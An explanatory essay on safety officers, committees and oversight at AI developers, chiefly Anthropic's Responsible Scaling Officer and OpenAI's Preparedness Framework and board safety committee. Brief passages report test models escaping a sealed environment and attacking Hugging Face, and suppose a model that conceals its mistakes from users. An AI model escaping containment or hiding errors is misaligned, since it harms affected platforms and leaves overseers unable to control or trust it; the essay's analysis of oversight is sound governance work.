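# Internal safety roles at AI developers: formal duties, authority and accountability

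## What internal safety roles are and what powers they can hold

An internal safety role is a post, team or committee inside an organisation that is assigned to find, assess or handle safety problems. Banks, hospitals and nuclear plants have long had such roles. Companies that develop artificial intelligence began to create them more recently, partly because of concern that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developers' control. Titles vary (risk officer, safety lead, ombudsperson, safety committee), and it is hard to tell from a title what its holder can do when something is wrong.

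After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these policies against practice in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Seven scored zero for internal audit, a unit that checks whether controls work and reports to the board as well as management. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Only Anthropic had described a dedicated officer in any detail, and the reviewers could not tell whether that officer made decisions or advised the people who did.

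### Duty, authority and accountability

Job descriptions often don't distinguish between formal duties, authority and accountability. A formal duty is a task that a law, contract or published policy assigns to the holder of a role. Authority is what the holder can order other people to do. Accountability concerns who answers for a failure, to whom, and with what penalty.

Suppose a company's policy gives its head of model safety a duty to test every new model for dangerous abilities and write a report before release. If the head of product can read the report and release the model anyway, the head of safety has only advisory power, meaning that the decision-maker is free to reject their opinion. If the release then goes badly, the head of safety might lose a bonus for a careless report, while the head of product faces no penalty for ignoring a careful one. The duty won't have much effect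 unless both people are accountable, and a policy can easily leave out the head of product.

US prosecutors face a version of this problem when they decide how much credit a company deserves for its efforts to obey the law. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), they have to find out whether the company runs a real programme or a "paper program". To learn how much authority compliance staff have in practice, which an organisation chart doesn't show, they ask, among other things, whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because those staff objected.

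### The powers in rising order

The powers below are listed from weakest to strongest, based roughly on how much freedom each leaves the manager whose work it affects.

1. Receive concerns. An engineer who believes that a colleague skipped a safety test can write to a named officer, who has to accept the message and log it.
2. Get information. The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA, the auditors' professional body, holds that internal auditors need "unfettered access" to people, resources and data.
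3. Investigate. The inspector general of the US health department expects a health company's compliance officer to investigate allegations of wrongdoing independently, according to a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *A Practical Look at OIG's New Compliance Guidance* (2023).
4. Advise. In the OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, a Safety Advisory Group recommended next steps to the company's leaders, who could also decide without it.
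5. Escalate inside, which means taking a concern to a higher authority such as the chief executive or the board. Amazon's framework had the team that tests models report any result above a danger threshold to senior leaders.
6. Report outside. Developers that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code under the EU's AI Act, undertake to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.
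7. Withhold approval. The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, in the version that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, included approving relevant decisions to train or deploy a model.
8. Stop work. A laboratory safety officer sees that a fume hood has failed and orders the experiment to end at once.
9. Compel remediation. The same officer orders the head of the laboratory to replace the fume hood by Friday, and the head of the laboratory has to do it.

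Stop authority includes both withholding approval and stopping work already under way. If the holder does nothing, a project that needs approval waits, but one already running continues until somebody notices the danger and orders a stop, often against colleagues who have spent months and a lot of money on the work. The order has much more force if only the board can cancel it than if the chief executive can cancel it the same afternoon, in which case it is close to strong advice.

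Stopping is also different from remediation, which means correcting the problem. In the laboratory example, the experiment has ended, but the hood is still broken and someone may well use it next week. In other cases, there is nothing to stop. If a manager has retaliated against an engineer for speaking up, halting a project doesn't help the engineer, but an order to restore the engineer's job or pay would.

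A stronger power does not always include the weaker ones. An officer who must sign off on a release but cannot see the raw test results has to rely on whatever the product team chose to send. In the European code, the commitment to report externally is made by the company, so an individual officer has that power only if the officer can file the report without first getting a manager's consent.

### Four kinds of role

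Organisations usually spread these powers over several people. The best-known scheme for this is the IIA's Three Lines Model. The first line is the managers who run the business and own its risks, the second is the specialists who monitor and challenge them, and the third is internal audit. The board is above all three. The institute replaced its earlier paper on the model in July 2026, but Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, found the core structure unchanged. The model helps sort four kinds of role that recur across industries, although one of them falls outside it.

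The line officer runs safety work as part of ordinary management, hiring the testers, setting their priorities and deciding which safeguards to build. The European Commission's code favours giving ownership of severe risks to executives who also run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or the head of product. This makes sense because those executives can change the model more quickly than anyone else, but the company also rewards them for shipping it.

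A compliance officer checks whether others follow the rules. In the health guidance that Goodwin summarises, this officer advises the chief executive and the board, chairs a compliance committee, helps plan monitoring and audits, and investigates allegations. The European code describes a similar role, an executive-level risk officer who supports and monitors the company's handling of severe risks. Neither description includes the power to give managers binding orders. The IIA said in the earlier version of its model that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge are part of how management makes decisions.

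The ombudsperson works outside the normal chain of management, receives concerns and seeks a resolution, usually without the power to order one. This is by design. Under the standards of the International Ombuds Association (IOA), an ombudsperson has no formal role in policymaking, enforcement or discipline beyond the ombuds office itself. Stanford Medicine's *Ethical Standards* for its ombuds office likewise rule out binding decisions and describe the office as off the record. Workers may confide in an ombudsperson because the conversation does not start a formal process, but it may also leave no record that could later be used to hold a manager to account. The IOA reported that in February 2026 the American Bar Association urged US states to pass a model act on ombuds offices, which would give the role a basis in statute. Some American compliance officers and customer service staff have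 the title without following the IOA's standards, according to its *What Do Organizational Ombuds Do* (2020).

The board committee oversees the other safety roles. It can question the chief executive, and the full board can usually replace them, which no officer can do. But the committee depends on the information other people give it, and internal audit exists largely to make up for that weakness. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) traces internal audit back to the 1930s and finds little evidence that internal or external checks at AI developers yet cover company-wide governance or whether a company follows its own safety framework. Existing checks deal mostly with narrower technical claims.

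### What protects independence

A safety role is independent to the extent that the people whose work the holder examines cannot punish the holder or deny the role funding. Five conditions affect how independent a role is.

The reporting line comes up most often. American health regulators want a compliance officer to report to the chief executive or directly to the board. Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) explains that they also don't want the officer to lead or report to the legal or finance department. A general counsel's job is to defend the company, which can conflict with finding out what it did wrong. The IOA similarly wants ombuds programmes to report as high in the organisation as possible.

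Who appoints and removes an officer may matter more than whom the officer reports to, since an officer whom the chief executive can dismiss at will risks their job each time they object to a project the chief executive likes. For internal audit, the IIA leaves hiring and firing the chief auditor to the board, which should also meet the auditor without managers present.

A safety officer whose bonus depends on launch dates has a financial reason not to delay a launch. The U.S. Department of Justice has prosecutors compare the pay and rank of compliance staff with those of other important departments, and look at how quickly such staff leave. Prosecutors also ask whether management has refused requests for resources, and on what grounds. The European Commission's code covers access to information and computing power as well as money and staff. Computing power matters at an AI developer because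 safety testers may need the same machines that research teams want for training.

The last condition is that the person holds no second job that conflicts with the first. The European code bars its risk officer from also being responsible for research or product development, with a looser rule for small companies. The IOA bars ombudspersons from any other post that would compromise their independence or could reasonably appear to. The IIA is a little more flexible, accepting on its *Statements of Position* page that a chief auditor may take on second-line duties if safeguards are in place.

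None of the five conditions gives the holder any authority, and in practice roles with more independence tend to have less authority. Internal auditors stay independent by declining to make management's decisions, and ombudspersons do much the same. IIA-Australia (2026) places the first two of the three lines inside the line management structure and only the third outside it. As a result, the people best placed to order a correction often have something to lose from it, and those with the most protection can only describe the problem and wait for someone else to act.

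### When a problem counts as resolved

Organisations that handle complaints often count the cases they have closed administratively, whether or not anyone corrected the problem. A more demanding definition uses four tests: someone investigated the concern, someone with the authority to do so ordered a correction, someone verified that the correction worked, and someone told the reporter the outcome. The person who verifies the correction should preferably not be the manager who made it. Telling the reporter matters because the reporter often knows the original problem better than the investigator does and may see at once that the correction missed it. A reporter who hears nothing also has to guess whether to try again or go to a regulator.

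American prosecutors look for some of the same things, including whether a company monitors the outcome of its investigations and holds people accountable for the response. The U.S. Department of Justice suggests testing a hotline by tracking a report from start to finish.

The measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 100 safety reports in a year and closes 95 of them. Its investigators find 40 of the 100 substantiated, meaning true in substance. Managers correct the problem in 12 of those 40 cases, and an independent checker verifies each correction.

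The closure rate is 95 out of 100, or 95%. The remediation rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%. The remediation rate leaves out the 60 unsubstantiated reports because investigators did not establish that there was anything to fix. The other 28 substantiated reports have no verified correction, and the company must have closed at least 23 of them, since only five cases are still open. Managers may have fixed a few of these problems without anyone checking, but the company could not prove that they did.

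The 30% remediation rate also needs some caution, because it depends on how strict the investigators are. If they had accepted only 15 reports as true, with the same 12 corrections among them, the rate would be 80%, and the workplace would be no safer. Readers therefore need to know the number of reports and the standard of proof as well as the rate.

### Whether a role needs the power to compel

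A safety role may not need the strongest power on the list. Many managers fix a problem once they hear of it, because they did not know about it and do not want an accident either. An officer who can only advise can still do so in writing, and a manager who overrides a written warning has to consider that a court or a board member may later read it. An officer who can escalate a concern can also rely on the authority of more senior people. People may also say more to someone who has no power to compel action, as ombuds offices assume.

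The power to compel can fail in several ways. Its holder may be captured, coming to see each question as the managers do after years of working beside them and depending on their goodwill. Managers may avoid the holder by describing a project so that it falls outside the rules, or by sharing less. Or the chief executive may give the power to somebody who can be relied on never to use it. Formal design has disappointed people before. Turner, writing for risk practitioners, asked why the simple three lines scheme gets a "perfunctory response" from them and why people so often cite it as the point of failure in scandals.

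The effect of an unused power is especially hard to judge. An officer may never have stopped a release because product teams fear a refusal and fix their models beforehand, or just as easily because the officer does not dare. The number of refusals is zero in both cases. Telling them apart requires tracing particular problems to see whether a team changed a model after the officer objected, how long that took, and who checked the result.

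## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its safety framework, published in September 2023. Later versions kept the post but changed much of the framework around it, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is the ninth version of the framework and the fifth of 2026, so any description of the officer's powers needs a date. The framework is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with its obligations under laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents.

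### The six duties

The officer is a "designated member of staff" responsible for carrying out the framework. The table pairs each of the six listed duties with the closest power in the ascending order described earlier.

| Duty | Nearest power | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Propose updates to the framework | Advise | Little: the chief executive proposes changes too, and the board decides |
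| Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model | Withhold approval | Which decisions are "relevant" |
| Review major contracts for consistency with the framework | Get information and advise | Whether a contract can go ahead after a bad review |
| Oversee implementation, including sufficient resources | Advise, possibly more | Whether the officer can move staff or computing power |
| Receive and address reports of noncompliance | Receive concerns and investigate | Whether "address" includes ordering a correction |
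| Make judgement calls on what the framework means | None on the list | Whether anyone can overrule the officer's reading |

Only the approval duty clearly gives the officer authority to stop a project, and it works better at the start than in the middle. If a model already in use inside the company starts behaving dangerously, no listed duty expressly lets the officer order colleagues to shut it down. The officer could perhaps argue that leaving it running is also a deployment decision. The list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic may have given the officer further powers internally.

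Interpreting the policy may matter more than most of the officer's other duties, though it looks clerical. Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which safeguards a future model will need. It now asks for a strong argument that the model is safe enough, and someone has to decide what counts as strong.

In one situation, the officer can compel Anthropic to act without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic must commission a full external review when a Risk Report, its regular public assessment of its models, covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". This means the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not tell whether to agree with the report. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that judgement alone.

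### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, which safeguards they have, and whether the benefits justify the remaining danger. Internal experts write the draft, and colleagues then review it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft with the reviewers' comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Trust.

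According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share offering, the Trust's members have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They hold a special class of stock that pays them nothing but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the Trust, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it elects. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the right to request an external review of a Risk Report, a say over who carries it out, and regular briefings, according to the company's history of the framework (Anthropic, 2026).

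The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with rivals, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. Suppose the company finds that a model could help a small team make a biological weapon. If it argues that little danger remains because its filters catch nearly all such requests, the chief executive and the officer can approve that argument by themselves. If it concedes that the danger is high but argues that holding back would protect nobody because three competitors already sell equally dangerous models, both the board and the Trust must approve.

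The extra check is sensible, because a company can nearly always point to a rival. But Anthropic has not named anyone to decide when the comparison with rivals plays the "major role" that triggers the check, and the officer's duty to interpret the framework seems to cover this. If so, the officer, who is one of the two people making the decision, also helps decide whether the board reviews it. Directors and trustees see the report afterwards and can object then, but the company may already have acted on it.

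The framework also has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. One reading is that both must approve, so the officer can block a model by refusing. The officer's separate duty to approve development and deployment decisions supports this reading. The other reading is that the chief executive, as the officer's superior, can treat a refusal as advice. Much then depends on who appoints the officer, who can remove them and to whom they report, none of which the framework covers. A chief executive who could replace the officer could get around a refusal that way. For internal auditors, the IIA leaves hiring and firing to the board. Anthropic could settle the matter with two rules, one requiring both approvals and one sending disputes to the board before the model goes any further.

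Risk Reports also don't coincide with every release. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model that only its own staff use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use such a model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. That helps the company learn from a bad decision, but while the model is new, the main internal check is the officer's approval.

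### One complaint, step by step

Staff can report a suspected breach of the framework under a separate noncompliance policy, which Anthropic revised internally in February 2026 and posted publicly in March. AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, says in its analysis that other misconduct and violations of law fall under different policies, which Anthropic had not published. The channel also seems open to some outsiders, such as research partners and organisations that test models.

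Suppose an engineer discovers that a system for monitoring Claude's work inside the company has been switched off for a month. The last Risk Report described this system as a safeguard, and nobody has recorded the change. This may well be a breach, because Anthropic has promised either to keep its practices in line with such descriptions or to track and report noteworthy departures from them.

The engineer can begin with an informal inquiry, an option introduced by the February revision. This can clear up a misunderstanding with little effort, since another team may have moved the monitoring to a different system. But an informal inquiry does not count as a report, so it does not trigger the company's duties to investigate, document and tell the board. If the engineer accepts a colleague's mistaken reassurance, the board may never hear about the gap.

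A formal report can be anonymous or signed. According to AIWI, Anthropic uses an outside reporting tool, NAVEX, for anonymous reports. An engineer making a report must be able to choose who receives it, and the options must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic must then investigate promptly. The officer is the default investigator because the officer's duties include receiving and addressing these reports.

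If the investigation substantiates the report, Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" and a written record of the findings. Here that would presumably mean switching the monitoring back on and checking what the models did while it was off. Anthropic makes this promise as a company and does not name anyone who can order the infrastructure team to do the work promptly, so it is unclear whether the officer can compel the fix or has to persuade the team's manager.

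The board receives a quarterly update on noncompliance reports, including those that investigators did not substantiate. This is one of the system's better features because it lets directors notice if investigators are rejecting nearly every report. When a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. The Trust is not listed as a recipient. Its regular briefings cover Risk Reports, so it would normally learn of a complaint from directors or from someone who chose to mention it.

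The framework includes two of the four tests for a resolved problem, investigation and correction. It does not require anyone independent to verify the correction or anyone to tell the engineer what happened. Both would be easy in this example. The engineer could probably confirm within minutes that the monitoring was running again.

Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. However, it has loosened a requirement that helped staff notice breaches. Until July 2026, it had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. These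 are reasonable grounds, but someone who has not read the full description of a safeguard is less likely to notice that a team has stopped following it.

### Complaints about the officer

A report about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member, which takes the complaint above the officer's level. But this requirement does not by itself prevent the officer from also receiving the report, and it does not settle who investigates. A clearer rule would remove the officer from the case and give it to a named director who has no management job.

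The choice of director matters because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. Either of them would satisfy the wording. Suppose an employee alleges that the officer approved a Risk Report knowing it was misleading. The complaint could satisfy the wording by reaching only the chief executive, who also approved the report and, with the officer, has the most to lose from an investigation.

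Complaints that do not appear to be about the officer pose a harder problem. An engineer might report that a team released a model without meeting the framework's requirements. If the officer approved the release on a generous reading of those requirements, the officer is handling a complaint about their own decision, with authority to interpret the rule in dispute. Even an officer acting in good faith could misjudge the complaint, because people who have thought hard about a decision tend to find their reasons convincing the second time as well. The engineer can choose the other executive instead, but only if the engineer knows who approved the release.

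### Founders as safety officers

Both people known to have held the post are co-founders of Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer, held it first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. Kaplan appears to have still held the post in February 2026, because Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the chief science officer among those with a veto over big advances in capability.

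A chief science officer who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer has to judge models that he or she helps to build, a combination that the European Commission's code generally bars. A founder with a large shareholding also has a personal financial stake in whether the company meets its revenue targets. Anthropic has been worth more than a trillion dollars since its shares began trading in November 2026. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive "a missed revenue target".

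The argument for appointing a co-founder is that seniority gives the role weight. A mid-level compliance officer who told Amodei to delay a model might be left out of the next meeting. A co-founder is harder to ignore or dismiss, understands the research well enough to recognize a weak argument, and has a vote of their own. The seven co-founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. A co-founder depends far less on the chief executive's goodwill than an ordinary employee would.

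The officer's seniority helps most when the founders disagree, and much less when they share a mistaken belief, such as that a new model is safer than it is or that a rival is about to overtake them. In that case the company needs someone who did not help form the belief. A founder could remain the officer who approves models, while someone with no research or product job handles complaints and compliance checks. At present one person holds both sets of duties, combining the roles that the previous section called the line officer and the compliance officer.

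### Shortfalls, rewrites and checks

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls from the framework's first year, its most detailed public account of breaking its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some tests of model autonomy without updating the framework, although the change arguably required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one area had not been designed to show the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

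Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. In response to the missing techniques, it began to track such gaps systematically. For the other three, it changed or clarified the rule, including extending the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That would be a good reason to change the rule, but the company that missed the deadline also set the longer one. A count of open breaches would show none, although testers had changed what they did in only one of the four cases.

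The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, went much further. It dropped Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that Anthropic had always been able to revise the framework and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Mowshowitz replied that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that a framework the company can change at any time ultimately depends on trust.

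Karnofsky is right that the old pledge was never irrevocable. But under it, an officer who wanted to hold back a model could show that the company's own rule required a pause, because the model had crossed a threshold and the safeguards were not ready. Colleagues who disagreed had to dispute the facts or rewrite the rule in public. Now the officer has to persuade the chief executive that an argument for safety is not strong enough, and reasonable people can disagree about that indefinitely. The officer still has the formal power to withhold approval, but using it depends more on personal judgement than before and so is probably harder.

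Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. It will delay if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fall short of theirs. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It also remains free to pause at any time.

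Future changes to the policy will follow the same process, in which the chief executive and the officer propose them and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust has to approve a Risk Report that relies on comparisons with rivals, but the board could remove that requirement even if the Trust objected. The trustees' main protection is their power to replace most of the directors, though Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

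The October 2026 share filing also revealed a board committee on safety and risk. The Standard reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither man works for Anthropic's management, so the committee would be a natural place for the officer to take a dispute with the chief executive. But the July framework refers only to the board as a whole and gives the officer no specific right to do so. Anthropic has also used an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominations and corporate governance committee.

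The framework requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and report whether it meets them. One goal was to become as good at finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated attack system with the results of its reward programmes for outside testers. Anthropic assessed this itself, but a dated public goal is still harder to neglect unnoticed than a general promise to improve, and an officer responsible for resources can cite the deadline when asking for staff.

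Outside checks on the officer's work are weaker. About once a year, Anthropic must commission a third party to examine whether it followed the framework's main procedures. The reviewer checks, for instance, whether the chief executive and the officer approved a Risk Report, but not whether the approval was justified. The framework does not require the company to publish the result of the review, or the numbers of complaints received, substantiated and corrected, which an outsider would need to calculate a remediation rate.

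### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Several safety researchers had broken with the company before the announcement. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and that more than 100 employees, including some senior leaders, were moving from building models to safety and security work.

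The delay doesn't prove that the internal safety roles work. Amodei, the chief executive, announced it in a personal essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and both news accounts attribute the decision to him and the company. Neither account mentions the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust, though any of them may have urged the delay in private. The framework requires approval to proceed but not to delay, so Amodei would not have needed the officer's agreement. His decision to wait therefore doesn't show what would happen if he wanted to proceed and the officer refused.

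Outsiders can verify little about the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in the October share filing that it had recently decided to delay training a new model by more than a month. The post accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk. It also reports an earlier, longer delay. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and, by Amodei's account, likely gave up much of a several-month lead. The company does seem willing to give up some competitive advantage for safety, whoever makes the decision.

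The more informative decision is due in January 2027, when Anthropic must either start training or extend the delay.

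## OpenAI's safety managers and its board safety committee

At OpenAI, five layers share the work that Anthropic gives mostly to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff test the models, and a manager called the Head of Preparedness has at times led them. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives decide, and a committee of the board can overrule the executives. Most of the rules are in the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the April 2025 version when it released its GPT-6 Astra model that September.

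OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The business is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It has its own board, but most directors sit on both.

### From a test result to a decision

The framework covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards during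 development as well.

Suppose testers suspect that a new model can guide a person with basic training through making a known pathogen. They run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the High threshold, that it has not, or that the model needs slower, more expensive tests, such as laboratory trials. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways the harm could happen and how well each safeguard worked in testing. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

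The recommendation goes to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster" a release, because leaders can decide without its participation. The group only advises on releases, but it has firmer authority over some earlier questions. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could come about, and it makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when staff are unsure.

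Company leaders appoint the group's members and its chair for one-year terms and choose whom to reappoint, so a member who often recommended against release could be gone within a year without being dismissed. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published in April 2025 when Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, reports a more benign reason from a company spokesperson, that the short terms were meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information. This gives the group some protection, because a chief executive who overruled it would find that hard to hide from staff.

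The framework gives testers no power to stop anything. This mattered in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some staff had emailed warnings before the breach. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says that responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

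OpenAI has since made pausing, rather than continuing, the default response to a serious security alarm, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This gives people well below the executives real authority to stop work, although OpenAI left open who may restart it.

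Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework under a separate policy on raising concerns. OpenAI's promise to correct substantiated problems uses the same words as Anthropic's, and neither company names anyone who can order the correction. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of the quarterly update that Anthropic's board receives.

### The Head of Preparedness

Under the framework's first version, in 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models, forecast risks and reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version assigns no decisions to the Head of Preparedness and refers only to a "safety organization leader" who works with the advisory group. The Head of Preparedness's influence therefore depends heavily on who holds the post and how much the executives listen.

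Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led OpenAI's Preparedness team until July 2024, when the company moved him to work on AI reasoning without a public announcement. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person at OpenAI with a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, and Tejal Patwardhan managed daily operations. By April 2025, Candela had also left the post and become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI said it had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread the preparedness work across several teams.

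About nine months after Candela stepped down, OpenAI advertised the post again. It wanted someone to lead the technical strategy and execution of the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Dylan Scandinaro took the job in February 2026. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied.

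Part of that disagreement may be about words, since a company can move a team's members into other groups, continue their work and deny that it dissolved the team. It would help to know who now sets the testers' priorities and decides their pay, and whether a tester can send a bad result to the Safety Advisory Group without a development manager's consent.

### Merging safety staff into development

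The argument for merging safety staff into the teams that build models is that they can influence the design early. A separate team that first sees a model shortly before launch can ask for a delay or more filters, but it cannot easily change how the model learned to behave. OpenAI's experience with Astra gives this argument some support. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the model's better behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of its early training data to the grading of its answers later in training. A reviewer who arrives at the end can do little about either. The Hugging Face breach also happened during development, long before any review for release.

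The argument against this arrangement is that testers may work for a manager whose launch date their results could delay. The results can suffer even if nobody lies. A tester may cut a trial short, or read an ambiguous score generously because the team has had a hard month. People who helped design a safeguard are also poor judges of whether it works. Unreliable results would then mislead the advisory group, the executives and the board committee, who all rely on what the testers report.

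People who build safeguards probably belong with the developers, but those who judge whether the safeguards are good enough need a separate manager and separate pay decisions. The Safety Advisory Group can partly make up for testers' loss of independence because it is allowed to ask for deeper tests or an outside expert's opinion, but it has to suspect a problem first. Some people would go further and give safety managers a veto.

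### What the attorneys general secured

When the board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair. The committee also gained the power to delay launches, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). The Preparedness Framework gives the committee somewhat less power. It can review decisions and demand reports, but the full board holds the power to reverse decisions.

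The committee's present authority comes from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the plan, and each obtained commitments in return for letting it go ahead. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the Delaware terms. The committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

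The last part of that power matters most. A new model could fall below every threshold for weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement but regularly conceal its mistakes from users. The Safety Advisory Group might have no grounds to object under the framework, and Altman could approve the release, but the committee could still order OpenAI to correct the problem first. This power to compel remediation is the strongest on the list in the first section, and Anthropic has published nothing that clearly gives its Responsible Scaling Officer as much power.

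Kolter told an interviewer that the agreements largely confirm authority the committee already had (Fortune, 2025). If so, the main change is that OpenAI can no longer quietly withdraw that authority, because two state officials have the terms in writing. Before October 2025, the committee's powers came from the board, which could presumably have taken them back at an ordinary meeting.

Other terms protect the chair's position. The chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's, but can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given on safety and security. On those subjects, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The ban on joining the company's board did not cover the committee's three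 other members, who all sat on it in late 2025.

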